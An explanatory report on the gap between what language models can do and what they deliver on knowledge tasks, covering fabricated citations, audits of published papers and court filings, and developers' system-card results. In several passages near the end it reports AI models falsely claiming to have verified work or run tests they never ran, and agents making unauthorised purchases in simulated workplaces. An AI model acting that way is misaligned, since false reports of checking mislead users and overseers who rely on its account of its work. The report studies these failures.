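# Why language models deliver less than they can on knowledge tasks, and what explicit checking changes

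## What a model can do and what it delivers

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text and then adjust to follow instructions. People use these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or through agent programs that can also search the web and edit files. Many of their requests are *knowledge tasks*, such as answering a factual question or writing a report with references. The success of a knowledge task depends on whether its factual claims and sources are correct.

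On knowledge tasks, a language model sometimes gives a wrong date or reference with no sign of doubt, then says it is wrong when the user asks whether it is right, even though the model has received no new information. The model seems able to have done better, but this example alone proves little, because a model may also abandon a right answer when questioned. Whether it could have done better also depends largely on what "could" means.

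Suppose a council officer asks a chatbot for a one-page summary of the research on 30 km/h speed limits in towns, with five references. The officer doesn't change any settings or ask the chatbot to check its work. The reply is *default output*, which is what a model produces from an ordinary request, at standard settings, with no instruction to check.

### How the page gets written

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far (the operator's instructions, the officer's request and any answer written so far) and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness that favours likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it picks the token that marks the end of the answer. The network runs about a thousand times to produce a page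 with references.

Now suppose the summary has just made a claim about pedestrian injuries and needs a reference for it. A surname common in road-safety research is probable at that point, followed by another surname, a year, a typical title and a journal that publishes such work. If the training text mentioned the right paper often, the probable continuation is the true reference. Otherwise, the program still picks a probable continuation, whether or not it is correct. The program calculates only from the text already in the conversation and the weights, which are the parameters set during training. No operation in the loop fetches a source and compares the finished claim with it. That check happens only if the user asks for it, the developer trains the model to do it, or an engineer builds it into the *scaffold*, the program around the model that supplies its tools, steps and prompts.

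*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors to training, which fits a model to the distribution of language. This would produce some falsehoods even if the training text had no errors, especially about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The paper warns against blaming word-by-word writing itself, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

A search tool does not supply the missing comparison either. Search results enter the conversation as more text and make the right tokens more probable, but the model still writes the reference itself. It can corrupt a record it has just retrieved, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out. Many current models also write out some thinking before they answer, and a setting called *reasoning effort* controls how much. That thinking may well include a check, but the same loop produces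 it, and nothing guarantees that it will include a check of the third reference.

### Four things "capable" can mean

Say the summary dates one town's speed limit to 2009, and the true year is 2011. Was the model capable of getting it right?

In the weakest sense it was, if the fact is stored. The facts in a model's weights, available without search, are its *parametric knowledge*, and *encoding* means that a particular fact is among them. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most commercial models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, define encoding by behaviour. They give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact, cut off just before the answer, and ask it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question in its place. They do this eight times with the model's thinking switched off, so that a lucky inference does not pass for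 memory. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

and a fact counts as encoded if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one of the two tasks.

A model may also *recognise* the right answer, for example by picking 2011 from a list of four years or rating the sentence with 2011 above the same sentence with 2009. It can do this even when it fails to produce the answer itself. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents a model that ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but did not generate it in 1,000 attempts. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model judges candidate answers and how well it produces answers. A model with no such gap has less to gain from reviewing its own work.

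*Recall* means that the model can produce the fact when asked. Calderon and colleagues use a much stricter test for recall than for encoding. The model must correctly answer all four of their questions about a fact, which cover two phrasings and both directions (when did the town bring in the limit, and which town brought in its limit in 2011). Some facts come out only when the model thinks first, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall by supplying the first token of the answer and checking whether the model can finish it. Recall therefore means that the model can produce the fact under favourable conditions, and anyone reporting it has to state those conditions.

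The council officer gets only a page, without any of these tests, so all that matters there is whether the model delivers 2011 on that page by default.

These four senses do not always build on each other. A model can work out a fact it never stored, and picking at random from four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time. But usually some of what a model has stored does not reach its answers. Psychologists and linguists have long called the underlying capacity *competence* and what shows on a given occasion *performance*. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students, one who lacks the knowledge but passes a test by cheating, and one who has the knowledge but fails from anxiety. A language model can fall short of its competence for mundane reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length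 and constraints on the output among the things that affect performance.

The distinction between what a model can do and what it delivers is useful, but a claim that a model could have done better needs a measurement to support it. Without one, anyone can defend a model after a bad answer by insisting that it had the competence all along.

### The gap as a difference between two scores

*Elicitation* covers the prompts, tools, extra computation and training by which people bring out what a model can do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score under better elicitation and its score by default, on the same items:

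$$\text{gap} = \text{score}_{\text{elicited}} - \text{score}_{\text{default}}.$$

Suppose the officer's request is one of 40 like it, with 200 references in all. A reference scores one point if it exists, has the right details and supports the sentence it follows. The model scores 120 points by default and 160 when told to look up every reference and fix what is wrong, a gap of 20 percentage points.

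Measuring the effect of elicitation requires keeping the model, the items and the marking fixed, which is hard to arrange. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) multiply the losses from weaker set-ups to show how quickly they could compound, but they caution that four of their factors also involve a switch to a different model. Those factors therefore mix the effect of elicitation with progress between models. The paper's broader argument is that a capability claim that does not describe the elicitation behind it applies only to the configuration tested.

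If the better set-up behind the 20-point gap includes web search, the higher score reflects the model and the search engine together, and is not evidence that the missing facts were in the weights. The elicited score is not a ceiling either. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation was optimal, so a gap of zero means only that one particular set-up did not help.

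### What can be wrong with the page

The date of 2009 is a *wrong fact*, with or without a reference beside it. The references can have other kinds of errors.

One of the five is a *fabricated citation*, a reference or web address for something that never existed. It can look real because each field is plausible alone, even though the combination matches no publication. The examples in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) include author lists with real-sounding surnames from the field, plausible venues paired with titles they never published, and titles a few words away from a real one. The claim beside a fabricated citation can still be true. An AI-written financial report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion, a figure other sources confirm, but linked to a page that the researchers could not find even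 in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They conclude that the page never existed, which is almost certainly true, but the archive is too incomplete to prove it.

Another kind of faulty reference names a real paper but gets its bibliographic details wrong. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models supply missing references without web search. Many answers named a real paper with a working identifier. Of these, 97% had the right journal, but only about half had the right author list. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the co-authors were invented. Some other answers paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. In one case, a heart study was given the identifier of an orthodontics paper. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing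 Agents* (2026) calls invented details "fabricated" values and details taken from another paper "substituted" values. It separates the two because a fabricated value suggests that the system retrieved nothing, while a substituted value suggests that it retrieved the wrong record.

In a third kind of bad reference, the *unsupported citation*, the paper exists and every detail of the reference is right, but the paper does not support the sentence that cites it. Checking that the paper exists does not catch this. The officer's page has an example, which cites a study of residential streets in a single city as if its finding applied to towns in general. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the citing sentence with the passage that should justify it, and sorts the failures into nine categories. Some are nearly mechanical, as when 30% of participants becomes 50%,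 or an effect is reported as no effect. Others take some understanding to spot, as when difficulties with analysing Twitter become difficulties with all social media, or the source supports only half of the claim.

One sentence can contain several errors. *Deep FinResearch Bench* describes a report that gave February 2024 as the end of a British competition inquiry into Amazon and cited the regulator's own page, but the timetable on that page lists the closing date as 3 November. The claim has both a wrong date and a citation that does not support it, so error counts from different studies cannot simply be added together.

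Last, the officer's page ends with the line "I have verified all five references." The model generated that line in the same loop as the references, without looking anything up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which the model changed a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only assigned the expected result. A confident tone does not show that a statement is true. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) records a session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 mixed accurate tables with three invented statements about a study's design, all in the same confident voice. The author noticed only because the account was inconsistent, and then checked the documents. A single session shows that this can happen, but not how often.

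### What the checker sees

A *verification step* is a separate operation that tests claims already written. The writer then keeps, corrects or removes them. How much the step can catch depends largely on what the checker can see.

The simplest way for the officer to request a check is to type "please check that" in the same conversation. The model then has the request, its own draft and any search results in view. If it has only its own knowledge and reasoning to go on, this is an *unaided check*. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) raises the concern that this history anchors the model's judgement, so that it tends to approve its own work. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts a partial remedy from earlier work, in which the model writes questions about the facts its draft relies on, answers each one with the draft out of view, and then compares the results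 with the draft.

*Fresh-context review* goes further by giving a new session the finished page without the conversation that produced it. In principle this removes the anchoring, but the advantage is in doubt because a re-analysis in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found no significant difference between fresh-session and same-session review. Both sessions use the same weights, so anything the model never stored is missing from both.

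A *source-based check* consults something outside the model, such as a web page, a database or the rendered file. It can happen in either kind of session. The table shows what each check could catch in principle if the first two are done unaided.

| Error on the page | Same conversation | Fresh context | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | If the model can recognise the right one | The same, with less anchoring | Yes, if a reliable source covers it |
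| Fabricated citation | Only if the model can tell an invented paper from an obscure one | The same | Yes, by looking it up |
| Wrong bibliographic details | Only for papers whose details are in the weights | The same | Yes, by comparing every field with the record |
| Unsupported citation | If the source's text is in the conversation or the weights | Only if it is in the weights | Only by opening the source and reading it |
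| False claim of having checked | Yes, if the conversation shows every lookup | No | Only if the checker consults the log of the model's actions |

The bottom row goes against the usual advice to use a fresh reviewer. Without the history, the reviewer avoids being biased by it but also can't see the evidence of whether anyone looked anything up.

### The two claims

Advice to "ask it to double-check" relies on two claims. The first is that default output understates capability, meaning that the same model would score clearly higher on the same items under some better set-up. This is false for the officer's date if the year 2011 is not stored in the weights and the better set-up has no search.

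The other claim is that explicit checking closes this gap. This requires more, because the check has to find the errors, leave the correct claims alone, and replace what it removes with something true. A model could know much that it doesn't deliver and still judge its own writing poorly. A check against sources could also correct the text even if the model had already delivered everything it knew.

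## Audits of citation errors in published and professional writing

One way to see what language models deliver is to check finished work that people wrote with their help. Citations are easier to check than most claims because public indexes list most existing papers. The audits in this section therefore mostly count fabricated citations, and they miss most citations of real papers that don't support the claim.

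### Counting references that do not exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest audits, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers come from three servers where authors post work before peer review and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical articles. The three servers are arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

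Zhao and colleagues judged each reference by its title alone. They dropped the 18.2% of references that gave no title and looked up the rest in an index built from two open catalogues of research, accepting near matches such as a title that differed by at most three characters. This matched 95.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then removed references to non-academic items such as news articles and re-extracted titles that the software had garbled, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they checked Google Scholar and counted a reference as real if it listed the paper or if at least three records there cited it. The threshold matters because a fabricated citation can get its own Google Scholar entry once a single paper contains it.

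The references still unmatched at this point are not all fabricated. Some real works appear in none of these indexes, and that was already so before anyone had a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier unmatched rate as the error rate of their own method and counted only the excess over it:

$$U_{ivt} = \alpha + \sum_{t \neq t_0} \epsilon_t \, \mathbb{1}\{T = t\} + \gamma_v + \eta_{ivt}$$

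Here $U_{ivt}$ is 1 if reference $i$, to a work in journal or venue $v$, went unmatched in month $t$, and 0 if it matched. The term $\gamma_v$ accounts for some venues always being harder to match, and $t_0$ is November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The term $\epsilon_t$ is then the rise in the unmatched rate since $t_0$. Multiplying $\epsilon_t$ by the number of references in a month gives the estimated number of fabricated citations.

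| Collection | Excess unmatched rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated citations that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The headline estimate of 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025 depends on two extrapolations. The data stop in August, so the figures for the last four months come from a fitted exponential curve. The researchers also seem to have scaled the PubMed Central sample up to the whole library, because the count is roughly ten times what 0.27% of the sampled references would give. PubMed Central then accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total.

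The method also attributes to AI anything else that made references harder to match after November 2022. Two checks suggest this is not a large problem. Eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share they judged fabricated agreed with the model's estimate in all four collections. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44). Checking only titles lowers the estimate, because a reference with a real title and invented authors passes.

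Other audits also find that fabricated references are increasing, but their estimates of how common they are differ. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that the number of computational linguistics conference papers with such references rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. In *The Lancet*, a group led by Maxim Topaz identified 4,046 fabricated references in PubMed Central papers. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), these appeared in one paper in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The estimates by Zhao and colleagues imply a rate several times higher, since the share of PubMed Central papers with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about one paper in 70. The *Lancet* group verified only references that carried a standard identifier, so it would have missed invented references without one.

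The errors are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Error rates were highest in social science and computer science, and among authors working alone or in small teams. Last-named authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that less experienced authors find it harder to notice when a cited paper doesn't exist.

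An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated citations submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically audit reference lists. They catch some bad references only because papers that have them tend to have other faults, so the figure doesn't measure how often a reference check fails. Peer review removed an even smaller share. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained in the published versions.

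### Asking the models directly

Published papers show only the citation errors that remain after editing. To see what models produce before editing, other researchers prompt them for references, usually with web search off, and look up the results. Such studies measure what a model can reconstruct from what it learned in training.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten small and mid-sized models requests in four fields, without search, and compared 69,557 references with three databases. Each reference received a score out of 100:

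$$\text{score} = 60 \cdot \text{title similarity} + 20 \cdot \text{author overlap} + 20 \cdot \text{year agreement}$$

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and a reference needs 80 points to count as real. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80 and passes. A real paper cited with a quarter of its title changed and the wrong year scores 65 and fails.

On this measure, the failure rate ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. With a pass mark of 65, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%. The lower mark probably gives a better estimate of the rate of non-existent papers. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it found 71. More than half of the references counted as hallucinated in the headline figures are therefore probably real works with wrong details.

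Naser also varied the request. The failure rate for references was 55.0% when Naser asked for the most important papers on a topic ("seminal" works) and 74.1% when the request was for significant advances from 2020 to 2025 ("recent" works). All ten models did worse on recent work, which Naser attributes to older, much-cited papers appearing in far more training documents. Both figures are well above the 41.7% failure rate for the whole study, probably because the overall rate includes a third kind of request, in which models picked papers from a supplied list and had little chance to invent any. If so, the headline rates understate how often these models fail when they answer from memory.

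The wording of the prompts limits what the study can show about causes. A standing instruction told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, so a model confident in only five could not follow both rules. A worse problem is that the control prompt told the models not to cite anything. The absence of citations in all 3,030 control responses therefore shows only that the models followed that instruction. It does not support Naser's conclusion that requests for citations cause the fabrication.

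When a model ran the same prompt three times, the references it gave in at least two runs were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once. Repeating a prompt therefore gives some indication of which references to trust, even without looking them up. However, this filter favours famous papers and would throw out many obscure real ones.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models across 40 fields of computer science and obtained 331,809 usable references. The share that failed verification ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Newer references failed more often, from 28% of works dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025, which fits Naser's result for recent work. The prompt demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and ruled out an empty reply, so a model that could not recall enough papers was not allowed to give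 fewer. The models date from December 2024 to September 2025, so these rates should not be taken as those of current systems.

Unlike most such studies, *GhostCite* also tested models with search and step-by-step reasoning turned on. The average failure rate rose only slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%, though GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This is weak evidence against search, because Xu and colleagues set both options through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors' models, and they warn that its settings may not activate a vendor's own search tools. The failure rates of nine of the 13 models changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that search never ran for them.

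They also had each model judge 100 references, half of them valid, with the same options on. Average accuracy was 38%, while guessing would give 50%. A score that far below chance may reflect a flaw in the test, such as counting unreadable replies as errors, so it is weak evidence of how well models can check references.

The two studies found different results for the same model families. DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on 14.2% of references in *GhostCite* and 28.9% in Naser's audit. GPT-5 failed on 50.9% in *GhostCite*, while the smaller GPT-5-mini had the best result in Naser's audit. The prompts, fields and matching rules all differed, so a model's fabrication rate in one test does not transfer to another.

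### A rate of 17% that became 0.14%

In January 2026, Kemal İlter posted an audit of 50 recent survey papers about language models. It reported that 17.0% of their citations led to no digital object and treated this as evidence of widespread fabrication. A reader then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's breakdown of failures. İlter rechecked the data and, in November, replaced the paper with a second version that withdraws the result. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) traces the figure to faults in the auditing program.

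The program read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. It looked for DOIs, the standard identifiers of publications, with a search pattern that allowed letters and slashes to follow a complete identifier. When the space after a DOI was missing, the program included the next words, submitted the whole string, got no result and recorded the identifier as invented. Of the 154 citations it classed as broken links, 116 had DOIs with extra text attached this way and 33 had DOIs that were cut short.

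It also recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contain a third of all the references. The first version misstated the study period as 16 months, when the papers span four and a half, and nobody can reproduce its per-paper statistics from the archived data.

For the second version, İlter checked the 939 supposed phantom citations against the bibliographies in the papers' source files and found that none was fabricated. Automated checks found the cited work in 652 cases. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. The remaining 79 included real works with faulty identifiers and items such as web pages.

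The new audit found only 13 fabricated citations among the 9,012 references it could check, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Eleven of them were in two papers. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the original program had extracted nothing, so it had missed these as well as raising hundreds of false alarms.

Nine of the fabrications recombine parts of real publications. One cites Self-Refine, a real paper on models revising their own output, with the correct arXiv identifier but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the identifier would seem to confirm the citation. The second version has its own limits, because İlter was the only human coder who reviewed the verdicts, and the AI model Claude helped prepare them.

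The same problem affects any automated audit of something rare. If 14 references in 10,000 are fabricated, and a program catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, it will flag about 114 references. About 100 of those will be genuine, so an auditor who reports every flagged reference as a fabrication is mostly counting the program's errors.

Other audits also confirmed only a minority of suspect citations by hand. In a separate audit of published conference papers, Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million citations. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these and confirmed 739 as invalid. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 candidates and could verify 30 as hallucinated. Even a confirmed error may not come from AI. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in 16 papers, and it probably came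 from a website's "cite" button, which returns that title.

The total from an automated audit is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many false alarms it includes. Zhao and colleagues base their estimate on the years before ChatGPT, which works as long as matching errors stay constant over time. İlter's first version had no such baseline and treated failed lookups as evidence that a work did not exist. A person should check samples of both the references that pass and those that fail, because recombined references can look like minor variants of real ones. Eight of İlter's 13 fabrications first appeared as partial matches.

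### Reports and court filings

Outside research, the evidence is mostly individual cases. In October 2025 the accounting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, examined the report's 45 citations in its 2026 investigation *Chasing the Hallucinations*. According to the accounting news site Going Concern, five accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 gave a paraphrased title or false details for a real source, and the other 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

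The report also described AI projects at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four disputed the descriptions, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*, and the *Financial Times* verified the errors. KPMG removed the report. GPTZero infers the use of AI from the style of the mistakes, such as topics given as authors' names, so the tool and the prompt remain unknown. Whether or not AI wrote the text, emailing the four organisations before publication would have exposed the errors.

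A careful reader can catch some errors without checking a source, by comparing passages within the same document. EY Canada, another accounting firm, recalled a 2025 report on loyalty schemes in May 2026. According to AB magazine, the report's summary put the whole market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of it unused, while later pages put the unused points alone at over $200 billion.

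Courts offer a better record, because judges write down what went wrong. Charlotin's public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that had downloaded it. The growth is partly due to judges and opponents looking harder. The list doesn't include the total number of filings written with AI, so it can't be used to calculate their error rate.

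The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim from 2023. A lawyer with limited access to federal case law used ChatGPT for research, and the filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers needed to check them against a source. They instead submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, more for standing by the false citations than for the first mistake.

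Researchers also often fail to check references. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 respondents admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Some courts have begun to require such checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

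### Unknown models and missing comparisons

These audits can't show that the model behind an error could have done better. With published text, usually only the author knows which model supplied a reference, what the prompt was and whether search was on, and sometimes no model was involved. A fabricated citation from 2025 may have come from a free chatbot that had no search and had never stored a suitable paper, in which case it could not have supplied a better reference.

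The rate of fabricated citations in published text depends on what authors catch as well as on what models produce. Fabricated citations make up less than 2% of references in each of the four collections that Zhao and colleagues examined, while models prompted directly failed on 11% to 95%. Authors find many of their references without a model, and they delete some of the bad ones it gives them. The published rate could therefore fall because authors became more careful, even if the models stayed the same.

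Naser and Xu et al. knew which models and prompts they were testing, so their figures are closer to a default score, although asking for 30 references is unusual. Measuring an elicitation gap also requires a second score from a better set-up. Naser doesn't report one, and the only attempt to get one in *GhostCite* relied on a search setting that may have had no effect.

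## What developers and agent testers report about models in ordinary use

Developers know which model wrote an answer, at which setting, and whether it could search, details that an auditor of published papers usually cannot find out. When they release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a long document with the results of their own tests. Developers sell the models they test, but few outsiders see comparable data on ordinary requests.

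### Factual errors, with and without search

OpenAI built its current factuality test, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It counted how often a newer model made any error in the same conversation and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, which suggests that the gap between quick and slow answers has narrowed.

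OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates do not describe typical use. The selection also favours any new model, because the conversations were chosen for earlier models' errors and a different model would avoid some of those by luck. Users can flag only the errors they notice, which probably leaves out most invented co-authors.

Published error rates for older OpenAI models depend heavily on the test. The table has five figures for GPT-5 Thinking, the slower, reasoning version of the company's 2025 model. The launch figures come from OpenAI's chart. The others are second-hand, from the news site Aigazine and the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which both report OpenAI's results for a later model.

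| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, launch test with browsing | 4.5% | – |
| Responses with a major wrong claim, launch test with browsing | 4.8% | – |
| Wrong claims, later test | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error, later test | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| Average "hallucination" rate, apparently without browsing | 16.8% | 10.9% |

GPT-5 Thinking's rate of wrong claims fell by three quarters between the launch test and the later one, but its rate of faulty responses rose by half. The prompts, the grading or the model version must have changed, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

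A rate per claim also looks much better than a rate per answer. GPT-5 Thinking gave about seven correct claims per response in the launch test. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and the errors fall at random, an answer with seven claims contains an error with probability

$$1 - 0.992^{7} \approx 5.5\%,$$

and a page with 30 claims does so with probability 21%. According to Aigazine, an AI model with web access did the grading in the later test, so any error that this grader missed counts as a correct claim.

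GPT-5.2's error rate falls when it can browse. The 5.8% in the table is probably the rate with browsing, in which case search removed nearly half of the faulty answers. But access to search doesn't guarantee a good answer. All the models in OpenAI's launch chart had browsing on, yet GPT-5 Thinking made a major error in 4.8% of responses, the faster gpt-5-main in 11.6%, and the older o3 in 22.0%, even though o3 also reasons before it answers.

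### Admitting ignorance

A model that lacks a fact can still avoid an error by saying so. AA-Omniscience is a set of factual questions on 41 topics that models answer without search. Each answer counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the net score is the share correct minus the share incorrect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1. If $a$ is the share of abstentions, the share of wrong answers is

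$$i = \frac{1 - a - 0.57}{2},$$

which is at most 21.5%.

The net score doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. Suppose one model gets 75% right, gets 18% wrong and abstains on 7%, while another gets 60% right, gets 3% wrong and abstains on 37%. Both score 0.57, but when the first model lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one 72% of the time, compared with less than 8% for the second. The council officer would be much safer with the second model, even though it knows less.

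Real models also differ in this way. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on factual recall in AA-Omniscience but 15th on how often it declined instead of answering wrongly, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, so its net score was about the same. On another closed-book test, 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of questions correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a reader's notes on that model's card. It apparently answered the remaining 27% wrongly.

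Admitting that a tool or file is missing should be easier, because the evidence is in the conversation. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally need a search, but no search tool, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was missing. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic looks for similar failures in an automated audit. Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards play the users and simulate tools in about 4,100 investigations of each model, and Mythos 5 scores the transcripts. One score covers misrepresenting files, tool results or earlier messages, and another covers claiming that a task is complete or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 did better on both than earlier Claude models. The scores are averages on a ten-point scale, and Anthropic cautions that they depend on the scenarios chosen,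 so they can rank models but don't measure how often a user would encounter these failures.

Anthropic tested whether its models are lenient when judging Claude by having them grade the same bad transcripts with and without being told that Claude wrote them. Mythos 5, the judge in the audit, showed no clear bias, and Mythos 5.1 was more lenient to Claude by about 0.1 points out of ten. The test can't detect blind spots that the judge shares with the model it grades, which are a more serious worry.

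### Settings, prompts and prices

Whether a model checks anything depends partly on choices the user never sees. On Anthropic's programming interface, reasoning effort for Claude Fable 5.2 is "high" by default. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for people who build products on the model, recommends "medium" for chat and everyday knowledge work and "high" for research, so a company building a chatbot for council staff might well choose medium. The level affects both how much the model thinks and how many tool calls it makes, so at a lower level it may also look up fewer references.

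Anthropic reports in its guide that raising effort from medium to high improved scores on most of the coding and knowledge-work tests it tracks, but it doesn't give the size of the gains. This is an elicitation gap between two ordinary settings of the same model. Gains above high effort are uneven. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at high effort rather than maximum.

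The guide also warns that Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before finishing a long task and ends with a list of what remains, more often at low and medium effort. Anthropic offers a paragraph that developers can add to their instructions, asking the model to keep going while work remains. This advice shows that thoroughness is adjustable and that Anthropic doesn't regard the default as right for every job. But instructions have limits, since at medium effort and above, telling the model to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking first.

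Standing instructions can greatly improve one model's behaviour and do little for its successor's. OpenAI measured how often agents caused unintended harm in simulated workplaces, for example by making an unauthorised purchase. It ran each model with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which lists when the agent must ask for approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while that of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The test concerns actions rather than facts, but only the instructions differed between each model's runs.

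The model that answers may not be the one with the best scores. When Fable's safety filters block a request, a less capable model may answer instead. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, this was Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and AI research. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. Companies also sell different models for different work, which has a larger effect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work, which would include the officer's summary.

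Checking also costs money. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The officer's page of about a thousand tokens therefore costs four cents to write. Reading five papers of 10,000 tokens each to check the references would add 40 cents, not counting anything the model then wrote about them. The officer would gladly pay that, but a company serving millions of requests has a reason not to check every time. Customers can also reduce the delay by paying double for Anthropic's fast mode, which writes up to 2.5 times as fast.

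### Unchecked claims in agents' work

Anthropic advertises on its *Claude Fable* product page that Fable 5 "tests its own work". A coding agent can often do this by running the program it has written. But a model can also report a test it never ran. In a chat with no tool for running code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent of a browser game. It proposed two strategies and added, "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had run nothing.

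Anthropic examined this case with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The translation at those words was that the model had never run the test and was inventing an account of it. The model therefore seems to have had the information it needed to leave the claim out. But the tool's sentences are also generated by a model, so they could be wrong. Anthropic also mostly applied the tool to transcripts already flagged as concerning, so the case doesn't show how common this is.

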